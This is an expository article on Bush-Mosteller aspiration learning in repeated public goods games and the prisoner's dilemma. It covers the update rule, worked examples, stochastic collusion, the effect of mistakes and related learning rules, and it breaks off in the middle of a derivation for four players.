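# Bush-Mosteller aspiration learning in repeated public goods games

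## The repeated public goods game and the Bush-Mosteller learning rule

The Bush-Mosteller rule is a model of learning by trial and error. A player tends to repeat an action if its payoff is at or above a standard called the player's aspiration level, and to move away from it otherwise. Psychologists built the rule in the 1950s to describe animals and people in simple choice experiments. Social scientists later applied it to games in which each person earns more by holding back, although the group earns more if everybody gives. The public goods game is the usual example with more than two players. When the same people play it round after round, an obvious question is whether players who follow the rule end up giving a lot, giving almost nothing, or moving between the two.

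### The game

Every round, four players each receive one unit of money and choose how much to put into a common pool, from nothing to all of it. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, regardless of what they put in. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, simulated this game. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, had students in Japan play it with 25 yen each per round.

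Write *a* for a player's own contribution and *f* for the average contribution of the other three. The player keeps 1 − a and collects a quarter of 1.6 times the pool, which comes to 0.4 of everything the four players put in. The payoff *r* is therefore

r = 1 − a + 0.4(a + 3f) = 1 − 0.6a + 1.2f

If nobody contributes, a and f are both 0 and everyone earns 1. If everybody contributes the whole unit, everyone earns 1 − 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.6. But whatever the others do, a player gets back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute and so loses 0.6. The other three gain 0.4 each from that unit, or 1.2 in total, so the group's total payoff rises by 0.6. A player earns the most, 2.2, by keeping everything while the other three give everything, and the least, 0.4, by giving everything while the others keep theirs.

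Free riding means contributing little or nothing while sharing in what others contribute. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the general game, the temptation to free ride depends on the multiplier divided by the number of players. If this ratio is above 1, contributors get back more than they put in, so there is no dilemma. If it is below 1, contributing nothing is the dominant strategy, meaning it earns more than any other choice whatever the rest of the group does. Here the ratio is 1.6/4 = 0.4, and a single round has only one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone), in which nobody contributes.

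When the game is repeated, players who think ahead might contribute in one round in the hope that others will reciprocate in later rounds. Bush-Mosteller players do not think ahead, so if they contribute, it must be for some other reason.

### Where the rule came from

The core of the rule is the law of effect, which Edward Thorndike drew from animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) states that a response becomes more likely to recur in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. He adds that stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change.

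Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller gave this a mathematical form. In their model from *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (1953), one of two alternatives occurs on each trial, and each kind of event applies its own linear transformation to the two probabilities, so the new probability is a straight-line function of the old one. They applied the model to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, rats learning to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, and people in verbal learning and two-choice experiments. Their 1955 book, *Stochastic Models for Learning*, is the work later writers usually cite. *Markov Learning Models for Multiperson Situations, I* (Suppes and Atkinson, 1959) traces the treatment of learning as a chance process back only to a 1950 article by W. K. Estes, followed shortly by Bush and Mosteller's work, and extends the approach to several learners at once.

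A rat in a maze finds food or does not. A player in a game receives a number, and somebody has to say which numbers count as good. The economist Herbert Simon supplied a way of drawing the line. Simon (1953), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable, anything more as very satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory; psychologists, Simon remarked, would put the zero point of such a scale at the aspiration level. The argument was about limited brains. Finding the best option takes more information and more computing than real organisms have, so they look for one that is good enough, which Simon came to call satisficing. (Simon also let the aspiration level rise and fall with experience. In the basic model it stays fixed.)

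The learning rule that game researchers now use draws on each of these sources. As in Simon's house sale, a player becomes more likely to repeat an action if its payoff exceeds the aspiration level, and less likely if it falls short. The size of the change depends on how far the payoff is from the aspiration level, as in Thorndike's law.

In the model of Ezaki and colleagues, the player uses only their last action and last payoff. They do not observe what the others contributed, forecast anything, or work out which contribution would earn the most. They do not even need to know that other people are in the game. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) describes the two-player version similarly, with players who use their own past choices and payoffs and ignore everything about their counterparts.

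A Bush-Mosteller player carries a single changing number from round to round, whereas a player who imitates needs to know what the neighbours did and how much they earned. Q-learning, which Zheng and colleagues call the more influential approach in reinforcement learning today, keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of every action in every situation, including discounted future rewards. The Bush-Mosteller rule's simplicity is a good part of its appeal, though experiments would have to settle whether people actually learn this way.

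### The update

The learning rule changes a player's propensity, *p*, which always lies between 0 and 1. If players can only give all or nothing, *p* is the probability of giving. In the graded game, a player's contribution varies around *p*. Ezaki and colleagues draw it from a bell curve with mean *p* and standard deviation 0.2, and draw again if the result falls below 0 or above 1. A player with *p* = 0.6 might therefore give 0.7 in one round and 0.45 in another.

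After the round, the player's payoff produces a stimulus, *s*:

s = tanh(β(r − A))

*A* is the aspiration level and *β* > 0 is the sensitivity. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that equals 0 at 0, stays close to its input for small inputs, and flattens out towards −1 for large negative inputs and 1 for large positive ones. So *s* always lies strictly between −1 and 1, and is positive when the payoff exceeds *A* and negative when it falls short. If the payoff equals *A*, then *s* = 0 and the player learns nothing from that round.

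The rule also has to know which action to strengthen or weaken. With all-or-nothing choices there is no difficulty. With graded contributions Ezaki and colleagues add a cut-off, *X*, and count a contribution of X or more as cooperation and anything smaller as defection. The new propensity then follows from one of four lines:

| Last contribution | Last payoff | New propensity | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
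| X or more | satisfying (s ≥ 0) | p + (1 − p)s | up |
| X or more | disappointing (s < 0) | p + ps | down |
| below X | satisfying (s ≥ 0) | p − ps | down |
| below X | disappointing (s < 0) | p − (1 − p)s | up |

In the last line s is negative, so subtracting it raises the propensity. A player who held back and was disappointed becomes more inclined to give, without knowing whether giving would have been better.

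The factors p and 1 − p keep the propensity inside its limits. In the first line, the propensity rises by a fraction s of its distance to 1, which is 1 − p. In the second line, it falls by a fraction |s| of its distance to 0, which is p. Since the size of s is less than 1, a propensity that starts strictly between 0 and 1 never reaches either limit, however long the run of good or bad outcomes.

This also means that steps toward 0 or 1 shrink as p nears that end. With s = 0.25, a satisfied cooperator's p rises by 0.125 from 0.5 but by only 0.025 from 0.9. A dissatisfied cooperator's p falls more the higher it is. With s = −0.25, it drops by 0.225 from 0.9, nine times the gain at s = 0.25.

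### Two updates by hand

Ezaki and colleagues ran some of their public goods simulations with A = 0.9, β = 0.4 and X = 0.4. The few updates below use the same settings and are calculated by hand from the published rule.

Suppose a player with p = 0.6 contributes 0.7 while the other three average 0.2. The payoff is 1 − 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.82, which is 0.08 short of the aspiration level. The stimulus is tanh(0.4 × −0.08), or about −0.032. Because a contribution of 0.7 counts as cooperation and the stimulus is negative, the second line applies, and p falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.032 ≈ 0.58.

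Now suppose a player with p = 0.3 contributes 0.1 while the others average 0.5. This player earns 1 − 0.06 + 0.6 = 1.54, which is above the aspiration level of 0.9, so the stimulus is tanh(0.4 × 0.64) ≈ 0.25. A contribution of 0.1 counts as defection, and the result was satisfying, so the third line applies and p falls to 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.25 ≈ 0.22.

Both players become less likely to contribute, for opposite reasons. The one who contributed received a payoff below their aspiration, which discourages them from contributing again. The one who held back received a satisfying payoff because others contributed, and a satisfying payoff reinforces whatever the player did.

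With β raised to 3 and everything else unchanged, the first player's stimulus becomes tanh(−0.24) ≈ −0.24 and the propensity falls to about 0.46. The second player's stimulus becomes tanh(1.92) ≈ 0.96, and the propensity falls to about 0.01 in a single round. Even then, the second player still contributes about 0.16 on average, because contributions are drawn from a bell curve centred near 0 and negative draws are discarded. In the limit of infinite β, any satisfying payoff moves the propensity all the way to the action just taken, and any disappointing payoff moves it all the way to the other action.

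Whether a sensitivity of 0.4 is low or 3 is high depends on the units of the payoffs, because β multiplies a difference between two payoffs. With A = 0.9, payoffs in this game lie between 0.5 below the aspiration level and 1.3 above it, and β = 0.4 gives stimuli from about −0.20 to 0.48. If the same payoffs were counted in yen, with the 25-yen endowment that Horita and colleagues used, the first player's shortfall of 0.08 would become 2 yen and the second player's surplus of 0.64 would become 16 yen. With β still at 0.4, the first player's propensity would drop from 0.6 to about 0.20 and the second player's to practically zero. To restore the original behaviour, β would have to be divided by 25, giving 0.016. A value of β from one paper is therefore of little use in interpreting a value from another until the payoffs are on the same scale.

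The two-player model that Izquierdo and colleagues study avoids the problem by dividing the gap between payoff and aspiration by the largest such gap the game allows. The resulting stimulus lies between −1 and 1 whatever the unit of payoff, and a separate learning rate sets how fast players change their behavior.

### Three different thresholds

Three quantities in this literature go by the name of threshold, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

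The aspiration level A determines whether a player is satisfied with a payoff, and the contribution threshold X determines whether the rule treats a player's contribution as cooperation or defection. Neither threshold can be called higher than the other, since A is a payoff and X is a contribution. Of the two players above, the first contributed more than X but received less than A, and the second contributed less than X but received more than A.

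The provision threshold is a feature of the game itself. In public goods games that have one, nobody gets anything back until enough people have contributed or the pool reaches some total, just as a bridge is of no use half built. The four-player game above has no provision threshold, so every penny in the pool returns 0.4 of a penny to each player, however much the group contributes. Provision thresholds are close to the idea of critical mass, which Oliver and Marwell developed into a theory of how groups provide public goods and the sociologist Michael Macy used in models of adaptive learning.

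### Conditional and moody conditional cooperation

Conditional cooperation means contributing more after others have contributed more. In moody conditional cooperation, the strength or level of this response depends on whether the player cooperated in the previous round.

The second definition has to cover two patterns. In several experiments with the prisoner's dilemma (a game with the same conflict of interest but only two choices, to cooperate or defect), people who had just cooperated responded to their neighbours' cooperation and people who had just defected did not, so the mood changed the strength of the response. In Horita and colleagues' groups of four with fixed membership, participants responded to the others in either case, but those who had just cooperated gave more throughout, so the mood mainly changed how much they gave.

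Researchers commonly measure conditional cooperation by fitting a straight line to a player's contributions against what the others gave and taking its slope. *The determinants of trust*, a study of six OECD countries, uses stated intentions in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.6. Participants say how much they would give for each possible average contribution of the other three. Ezaki and colleagues fit such lines to simulated play, using the others' contributions in the previous round.

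The slope measures conditional cooperation, not how much people contribute. If everyone in a group contributes 0.9 every round regardless of what the others do, contributions are high but there is no conditional cooperation. A group whose members' contributions rise and fall together between 0 and 0.2 can show a steep slope while contributing almost nothing. Much confusion about aspiration learning comes from treating a slope as evidence that the learners have solved the dilemma.

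The slope also needs explaining, because a Bush-Mosteller player does not know what the others gave. The player responds to their contributions through the payoff. The table extends the two worked updates by matching each player with both a stingy group and a more generous one, again with A = 0.9 and X = 0.4.

| Propensity before | Own contribution | Others' average | Payoff | Next propensity, β = 0.4 | Next propensity, β = 3 |
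|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.54 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The two middle rows have the same payoff and so the same stimulus, but the propensities move in opposite directions because the player had just given in one case and not in the other. Comparing the rows in pairs shows the moody pattern. After a large contribution, the player is more inclined to give if the others were generous (0.64 against 0.58). After a small one, the player is slightly less inclined to give if the others were generous (0.22 against 0.27). An observer who recorded only contributions would think that this player was reacting to the group, at least after a large contribution.

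## Two players with fixed aspirations: how mutual cooperation locks in and how mistakes undo it

The updates so far took the other players' contributions as given. In a game the others are learning too, so each player's choice changes the payoffs from which everyone else learns. Researchers best understand the dynamics of the smallest case, which has two players with two choices each. Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, simulated pairs of Bush-Mosteller players to see whether they could reach lasting mutual cooperation without looking ahead.

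### The game and the rule

Their most studied case is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator 0. Both players have a fixed aspiration level of 2, so they are content with 3 or 4 and discontented with 1 or 0.

The game is equivalent to a small public goods game in which two players have 4 units each and contribute all or nothing. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each player earns 6 if both contribute and 4 if neither does. If only one contributes, the free rider earns 7 and the contributor earns 3. Subtracting 3 from every payoff gives Macy and Flache's numbers. This doesn't change how the players learn if their aspiration level is also lowered by 3.

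The largest gap between payoff and aspiration here is 2. Subtracting the aspiration from each payoff and dividing by 2 turns payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 into stimuli of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The learning rate *l*, which is between 0 and 1, then multiplies each stimulus. The factors p and 1 − p work as before. The table gives the change in a player's propensity after each outcome and the chance of that outcome when both players have the same propensity p.

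| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoff | Chance | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | p² | +0.5l(1 − p) |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | p(1 − p) | −lp |
| defect | cooperate | 4 | p(1 − p) | −lp |
| defect | defect | 1 | (1 − p)² | +0.5l(1 − p) |

With these payoffs and this aspiration level, if the players both cooperate or both defect, each player's propensity to cooperate rises by the same fraction of its distance to 1. If they make different choices, both propensities fall, because the cooperator's low payoff discourages cooperation and the defector's high payoff encourages defection. Two players who start with equal propensities therefore keep them equal for the whole game, so one number describes both.

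### Where the expected changes cancel

Multiplying each change by its chance and adding the four products gives the expected change in p over one round:

l(1 − p)[0.5(1 − p)² − 1.5p²]

The first term in the square brackets comes from mutual defection, which disappoints players and so pushes them towards cooperation. The second term combines the two mismatched outcomes, which push players away from cooperation with a total weight of 2p², and mutual cooperation, which offsets 0.5p² of that.

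The expression is zero when p = 1 and when (1 − p)² = 3p². The second condition gives p = 1/(1 + √3), or about 0.37. The expected change is positive below 0.37 and negative between 0.37 and 1. Macy and Flache call this kind of balance point a self-correcting equilibrium. If the players drift away from it, their experience on average brings them back. At this point, a player is disappointed in about 63% of rounds, whenever the other defects, and the average payoff is about 1.73, below the aspiration level of 2.

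At p = 1 both players always cooperate and earn 3, so neither has any reason to change. Mutual cooperation is a self-reinforcing outcome, meaning it satisfies every player and makes each more likely to repeat their action. It is the only such outcome in this game, because mutual defection disappoints both players and each mismatched outcome disappoints one.

### Stochastic collusion

Although the expected change pulls the pair towards a cooperation probability of 0.37 from almost everywhere, players can still reach 1 through what Macy and Flache call stochastic collusion. A chance run of matching choices moves them out of the self-correcting equilibrium and into lasting mutual cooperation.

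With l = 0.5, each matching round moves the propensity a quarter of the way to 1, and each mismatch halves it. Starting from 0.37, successive matches raise both players' propensities to 0.52, 0.64, 0.73, 0.80, 0.85, 0.89 and 0.92.

At the start of this climb, the players match in about 54% of rounds, and three out of four of those matches are mutual defections. The first step towards cooperation is therefore usually a round in which both players defect, get less than they aspire to and become more likely to cooperate. As the propensities rise, mutual cooperation becomes the more common kind of match, and matches become more frequent. The players match in 68% of rounds at p = 0.80 and in about 85% at p = 0.92.

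A mismatch can end the run at any stage. If both players' probability of cooperating has reached 0.80, a mismatch lowers it to 0.40, roughly where they began. Starting from the self-correcting equilibrium, the probability of seven matches in a row is about 1 in 28, and the probability of a run of matches that never ends is about 1 in 55. Because the pair can keep trying, they have a good chance of eventually locking in mutual cooperation.

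The pull back towards 0.37 persists as the players approach full cooperation. Suppose both have reached 0.9. With probability 0.82 they match and rise by 0.025, and with probability 0.18 they do not match and fall by 0.45. The expected change is 0.82 × 0.025 − 0.18 × 0.45, or about −0.06. The most likely movement is therefore towards full cooperation, but the average movement is away from it because the falls, though rarer, are much larger than the rises. Izquierdo and colleagues mapped both kinds of movement for this game and found that when both propensities are high, the most likely movement leads towards 1, although the expected movement everywhere short of 1 leads back to 0.37.

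Lock-in requires that the large fall never happens. Each round of mutual cooperation reduces the chance of a defection by about a quarter, so the chances across all future rounds have a finite sum, and the probability that no defection ever occurs is above zero. Izquierdo and colleagues estimate that when both players start with a cooperation probability of 0.9 and l = 0.5, they have about a 44% chance of cooperating in every round from the first onward. Pairs that fail to lock in fall back and eventually get another chance.

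"Lock-in" is a slightly misleading term. A propensity to cooperate that starts below 1 never reaches 1, so a defection remains possible after any finite number of rounds. Yet in some of Macy and Flache's experiments every simulated pair locked in. This apparent contradiction prompted Izquierdo and colleagues' study. They point out that a run in which the propensity reaches 1 has departed from the model's specification, and suggest computer rounding as a possible cause. In practice, players behave much the same whether the propensity reaches 1 or only approaches it, but the distinction becomes important once they can make mistakes.

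### Aspirations that are too low or too high

Everything above assumes an aspiration level of 2. Macy and Flache found that stochastic collusion is viable only within a limited range of aspirations. Below that range, mutual defection attracts the players more strongly than mutual cooperation does. Above it, even mutual cooperation leaves them dissatisfied.

The payoffs determine where the boundaries lie. The table combines a count of self-reinforcing outcomes with the convergence results that Izquierdo and colleagues summarise. It covers players who make no mistakes and start with propensities strictly between 0 and 1.

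| Aspiration level | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | all four | one of the four, depending on the starting point and chance |
| between 0 and 1 | mutual cooperation and mutual defection | one of the two, depending on the starting point and chance |
| between 1 and 3 | mutual cooperation | mutual cooperation, with probability 1 |
| above 3 | none | no settled outcome; long-run frequencies do not depend on the starting point |

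With an aspiration level of 0.5, two defectors earn more than they aspire to, so disappointment no longer drives them out of mutual defection. Repeating the earlier derivation with the new stimuli gives an expected change in the propensity to cooperate of −lp(1 − p)(1 + 2p)/7. This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the average movement is always towards defection, with no balance point in between. A pair can still lock into cooperation, but only through early luck or a high initial propensity to cooperate.

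With an aspiration level of 3.5, a similar calculation puts the balance point at about 0.43. These players cooperate somewhat more often than the pair at 0.37, but they never lock into mutual cooperation, because two cooperators who earn 3 each become less inclined to cooperate again. Their high aspiration also keeps them from locking into permanent defection.

Aspirations between 1 and 3 guarantee eventual cooperation, but near either end of that range it can take a very long time. At an aspiration of 2.9, mutual cooperation beats the aspiration by only 0.1. With l = 0.5, each such round closes less than 2% of the distance between a player's propensity to cooperate and 1, while being exploited still halves that propensity. At 1.1, mutual defection falls only slightly short of the aspiration, so the balance point drops to about 0.18, where both players cooperate in only about 3% of rounds.

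### Fast and slow learners

How long mutual cooperation takes to lock in depends heavily on the learning rate, l. Izquierdo and colleagues ran the original game 1,000 times at each of two learning rates, with aspiration level 2 and both propensities starting at 0.5. With l = 0.5, both players were very likely to have become almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With l = 1/16, the propensities still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

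Reducing the learning rate eightfold has such a large effect because slower learners need a much longer run of luck. At l = 0.5, seven consecutive matches lift the pair from 0.37 past 0.9. At l = 1/16, each match closes only 1/32 of the distance to 1, and the same climb takes 59 matches. Since the chance of a match stays near one half for much of the way, the probability of an unbroken climb drops from about 1 in 28 to roughly one in a trillion. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because a pair can still escape after a few mismatches, particularly when each one sets it back only slightly, but they show why waiting longer does not help much by itself.

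Izquierdo and colleagues describe what slow learners do in the meantime with three terms from the economists Binmore, Samuelson and Vaughan. In the medium run, the players are still adjusting from wherever they started. In the long run, they are near the first equilibrium where they linger. The ultralong run begins once the model's limiting behaviour describes play well. The slow pair stays near 0.37 in the long run and reaches mutual cooperation in the ultralong run. The fast pair reaches the ultralong run so soon that the distinction hardly matters.

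If learning is slow, the expected change is a good guide to the medium run. One can treat it as the speed of a smooth flow and follow the path from the initial propensities. The point on the path at time n × l, where l is the learning rate, approximates the pair's position after n rounds. Small steps average out the luck of individual rounds, so actual runs stay closer to the path when the learning rate is smaller. The path can be badly wrong about the ultralong run, and in this game it wrongly predicts that the players' propensities settle at 0.37 forever.

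No laboratory session lasts two million rounds. If people learned as slowly as the second pair, an experimenter would see occasional cooperation with no trend and might reasonably conclude that the players had reached their final behaviour. The theorem about eventual cooperation would still hold, but it would not help predict the data.

Flache and Macy originally defined a self-correcting equilibrium as a point where the expected change is zero and both reward and punishment are possible. Izquierdo and colleagues use a stag hunt to show that such a point is not always self-correcting. In a stag hunt, cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator, but cooperating alone is worse than defecting. In their example, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator earns 0, and the aspiration level is 0.5.

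For equal propensities, the expected change in this game is proportional to p(1 − p)(p − 0.5). It is zero at p = 0.5, so that point meets the old definition. But a pair slightly above 0.5 tends to move toward mutual cooperation, and a pair slightly below tends to move toward mutual defection. The corrected definition excludes the midpoint by also requiring asymptotic stability, which means that every path of the smooth flow starting close enough to the point stays close and converges on it. The point at 0.37 in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test.

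### What mistakes do

So far, players have always carried out the action they chose. Izquierdo and colleagues also studied players with "trembling hands", a term from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. After choosing an action, each player takes the opposite one with a small probability ε, and then learns from the action actually taken.

In the game with aspiration level 2, mistakes make permanent cooperation impossible. If ε = 0.001, one of the two players will mistakenly defect about once every 500 rounds even when both are fully inclined to cooperate. With l = 0.5, that defection lowers both propensities from about 1 to about 0.5. The players usually recover quickly, and the simulations show long stretches of cooperation with sharp interruptions. With l = 0.25, the pair typically takes many rounds to return because it tends to linger around the self-correcting equilibrium on the way. The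 players spend more time near full cooperation when mistakes are rarer.

At this aspiration level, then, mistakes interrupt mutual cooperation but don't lead to another outcome that satisfies both players. That changes when the aspiration level is lowered to l = 0.5. Without mistakes, about 70% of runs that start with both propensities at 0.9 end in mutual cooperation and about 30% in mutual defection. When Izquierdo and colleagues added mistakes, their simulations suggested that only mutual defection lasts. The high starting propensities no longer matter, because with mistakes the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where the players began.

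This happens because a single mistake weakens mutual cooperation but reinforces mutual defection. Near mutual cooperation, a player who defects by accident earns 4, finds this very satisfying, and becomes half as likely to cooperate next time. The exploited partner also becomes a little less cooperative. Near mutual defection, a player who cooperates by accident earns 0 and becomes less likely to do so again, while the other player earns 4 and becomes more likely to keep defecting.

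The players can leave mutual defection only if both cooperate in the same round. With ε = 0.001 and propensities close to 0, this happens about once in a million rounds, whereas a single mistake disturbs mutual cooperation about once in 500. Even after both cooperate, their propensities rise only to about 0.36, and from there they fall again on average.

Theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if the players still spend a positive share of their time there as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero. When there are several self-reinforcing outcomes, one may survive rare mistakes far better than another, so knowing that an outcome is self-reinforcing is not enough to predict where a pair will end up. Izquierdo and colleagues support their claim about mutual defection with simulations and the argument just given, and leave a general characterisation of the stable outcomes to future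 work.

Izquierdo's (2008) doctoral thesis, *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, covers both Bush-Mosteller learning and players who reason from past cases. It concludes that the most stable outcomes tend to be those where a player who deviates alone is hurt but the others are not. Mutual defection meets both conditions, since the deviator falls from 1 to 0 while the other player rises from 1 to 4. Mutual cooperation meets neither, because the deviator gains 1 and the partner loses 3. Ordinary equilibrium analysis considers only the effect on the deviator, but aspiration learners respond to their own payoffs whatever caused them, so harm to the other player sets off a second round of changes.

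### Proofs for noisy payoffs

Besides choosing an action by mistake, a player may misread the payoff, or receive one that varies for reasons unrelated to the game. Georgios Chasparis has recently proved results for a related learning rule that allows both mistakes in actions and disturbances in payoffs, with any number of players and actions.

*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) defines a learning rule in which a player always becomes more likely to repeat the action just taken. The increase is proportional to the payoff when the payoff is satisfying, and smaller but still positive when it is disappointing. Players occasionally choose at random, and their aspiration levels slowly follow the payoffs they receive instead of staying fixed.

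The theorem applies to any game with only positive payoffs, provided the learning steps are small enough and the noise is smaller than the smallest payoff. As random choices become rarer, play concentrates on states in which each player always uses the same action. The proof relies on the noise being able to change the size of a reinforcement but not its direction. Each repetition of an action therefore reduces the chance of doing anything else, and this chance shrinks fast enough that an endless run is possible, much as in the run of mutual cooperation from 0.9.

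That result leaves open which of these states the players favour. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, answers this for weakly acyclic games. In these games, players can get from any combination of actions to a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, by switching actions one at a time, each to their own advantage. For small enough learning steps and noise, the stochastically stable states are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

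The prisoner's dilemma is weakly acyclic because, starting from mutual cooperation, one player gains by defecting and then the other does too. Its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the theorem implies that learners of this kind end up defecting once all payoffs are positive, for instance after adding 1 to each. The same reasoning applies to the all-or-nothing version of the four-player public goods game, where the lowest payoff is already 0.4 and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

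This is consistent with Macy and Flache, whose players come to cooperate because mutual defection makes them less likely to defect again. Chasparis's rule lacks this route to cooperation because disappointment slows the growth of a habit but never reverses it, so two disappointed defectors still become more likely to defect.

Aspirations can still help under this rule when cooperation is an equilibrium. In a simulated stag hunt, Chasparis compared players who used the aspiration term with players who reinforced every action in proportion to its payoff. Players with the aspiration term spent most of their time at the equilibrium with the higher payoff for both, while the others spent most of theirs at the safer equilibrium with lower payoffs. This advantage appeared despite noisy payoffs and a 4% chance of random choice per round.

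### The Roth-Erev rule and the power law of learning

A Bush-Mosteller player with the same propensity in round 10 and round 10,000 responds to a given payoff in the same way in both. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's rule, which many experimental economists have used, gives experience more weight. Under this rule, a player keeps a running score for each action, adds each round's reinforcement to the score of the action taken, and chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total score.

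Suppose cooperation and defection both have a score of 2, so the probability of cooperating is 0.5. A reinforcement of 1 for cooperation raises it to 3/5, or 0.60. If both scores had been 20, the same reinforcement would raise it only to 21/41, or about 0.51. One round changes the probability less when the player's total score is larger.

Flache and Macy (2002), in *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, combined the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev rules in a model that contains each as a special case. They found that both rules can produce stochastic collusion. They also found that the Roth-Erev rule implicitly assumes that learning slows down with success and speeds up with failure, which they call the power law of learning. If reinforcements are measured from an aspiration level, a payoff above that level increases the total score and makes later learning steps smaller, and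 a payoff below it does the opposite.

This seems likely to help cooperation at both stages. Near the self-correcting equilibrium the average payoff is below the aspiration level, so the total score would tend to shrink and the steps to grow. A pair needs large steps to escape, as the comparison between fast and slow learners showed. After a long stretch of mutual cooperation the total would be large, and one mistaken defection would reduce the players' propensity to cooperate much less than it does for Bush-Mosteller players, who may lose half of it in a round. The same mechanism would also protect mutual defection if the aspiration level were low enough for that outcome to satisfy the players.

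The benefit depends on allowing negative reinforcements. In Roth and Erev's basic version, the reinforcement is the payoff minus the lowest possible payoff, so it is never negative. The total can then only grow, both players in every pair become slow learners, and each round of mutual defection adds to the score for defecting. Such players probably rarely escape mutual defection.

Izquierdo and colleagues note that many participants learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, contrary to what most reinforcement models in experimental economics predicted. Erev and Roth argued in 2001 that earlier models failed because they reinforced only single actions, cooperating or defecting. If players can instead reinforce whole strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, reinforcement can account for the cooperation. This explanation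 differs from stochastic collusion and demands more of players, since using tit for tat requires observing what the other player did. Macy and Flache's players don't need that information, but their aspirations have to fall in the right range and they have to learn fast enough to reach mutual cooperation by chance.

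## All-or-nothing contributions in groups: aspiration bands, group size and critical mass

At the self-correcting equilibrium, two players make the same choice in about half of all rounds, and these matches can let them escape it. In a group of four, all players rarely make the same choice. A group can also settle into arrangements that are possible in the two-player prisoner's dilemma only at very low aspirations, such as several satisfied contributors supporting a free rider. Both differences appear in the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6 when each player can contribute only 0 or 1.

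### Which outcomes satisfy everybody

If k of the other three players contribute, a contributor earns 0.4(k + 1). A free rider keeps the unit and earns 1 + 0.4k. When only some players contribute, the contributors earn less than the free riders, so everybody is satisfied only if the contributors are.

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Everybody is satisfied if A is below |
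|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | – | 1.6 |

Sorting the last column gives a set of aspiration bands. In each band, the outcomes listed are self-reinforcing.

| Aspiration level | Number of contributors in the outcomes that satisfy everybody |
|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 0, 2, 3 or 4 |
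| 0.8 to 1 | 0, 3 or 4 |
| 1 to 1.2 | 3 or 4 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 4 |
| above 1.6 | none |

Universal free riding is not stable when the aspiration level is above 1. Four free riders earn 1 each, which falls short of their aspiration, so they become more likely to contribute.

At any aspiration level below 1.2, one free rider can persist among three satisfied contributors. Each contributor earns 1.2 and would earn 1.8 by stopping, but a Bush-Mosteller player does not compare the two payoffs. The free rider earns 2.2 and has even less reason to change. Together the four earn 5.8, compared with 6.4 if all contribute and 4 if nobody does. The group therefore gets three quarters of the possible gain and shares it very unequally.

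When A is between 1 and 1.2, a single mistake can turn full contribution into three contributors and one free rider. Suppose A = 1.1 and one of four steady contributors accidentally keeps the unit. That player earns 2.2 and becomes more likely to keep it again. The other three still earn 1.2, so they remain satisfied. Because they keep contributing, unlike the exploited partner in the two-player game, their behaviour does not push the free rider back to contributing.

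### The equilibrium for four players

We compare the group with the pair at A = 1.3, where only full contribution satisfies everybody. This is also the average payoff when all four players choose at random. In *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, Flache and Macy (2006) likewise justify the aspiration level of 2 in their two-player games as the average payoff from random choice.

The payoffs run from 0.4 to 2.2, so the largest gap from the aspiration level is 0.9 in either direction. The stimulus is each gap divided by 0.9, and the learning rate l scales it, as in the version of the rule in *Learning* (Macy, Benard and Flache, 2017). If all four players have the same propensity p, the changes are as follows.

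| Other contributors | Chance | Change in p after contributing | Change in p after free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | −lp | +l(1 − p)/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | −5lp/9 | −lp/9 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | −lp/9 | −5lp/9 |
| 3 | p³ | +l(1 − p)/3 | −lp |

A player's propensity to contribute rises only in unanimous rounds. In every split round, all four players' propensities fall, because the contributors are disappointed and the free riders are satisfied.

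Weighting each change by its chance, and by the chance that the player contributes or free rides, gives the expected change in p:

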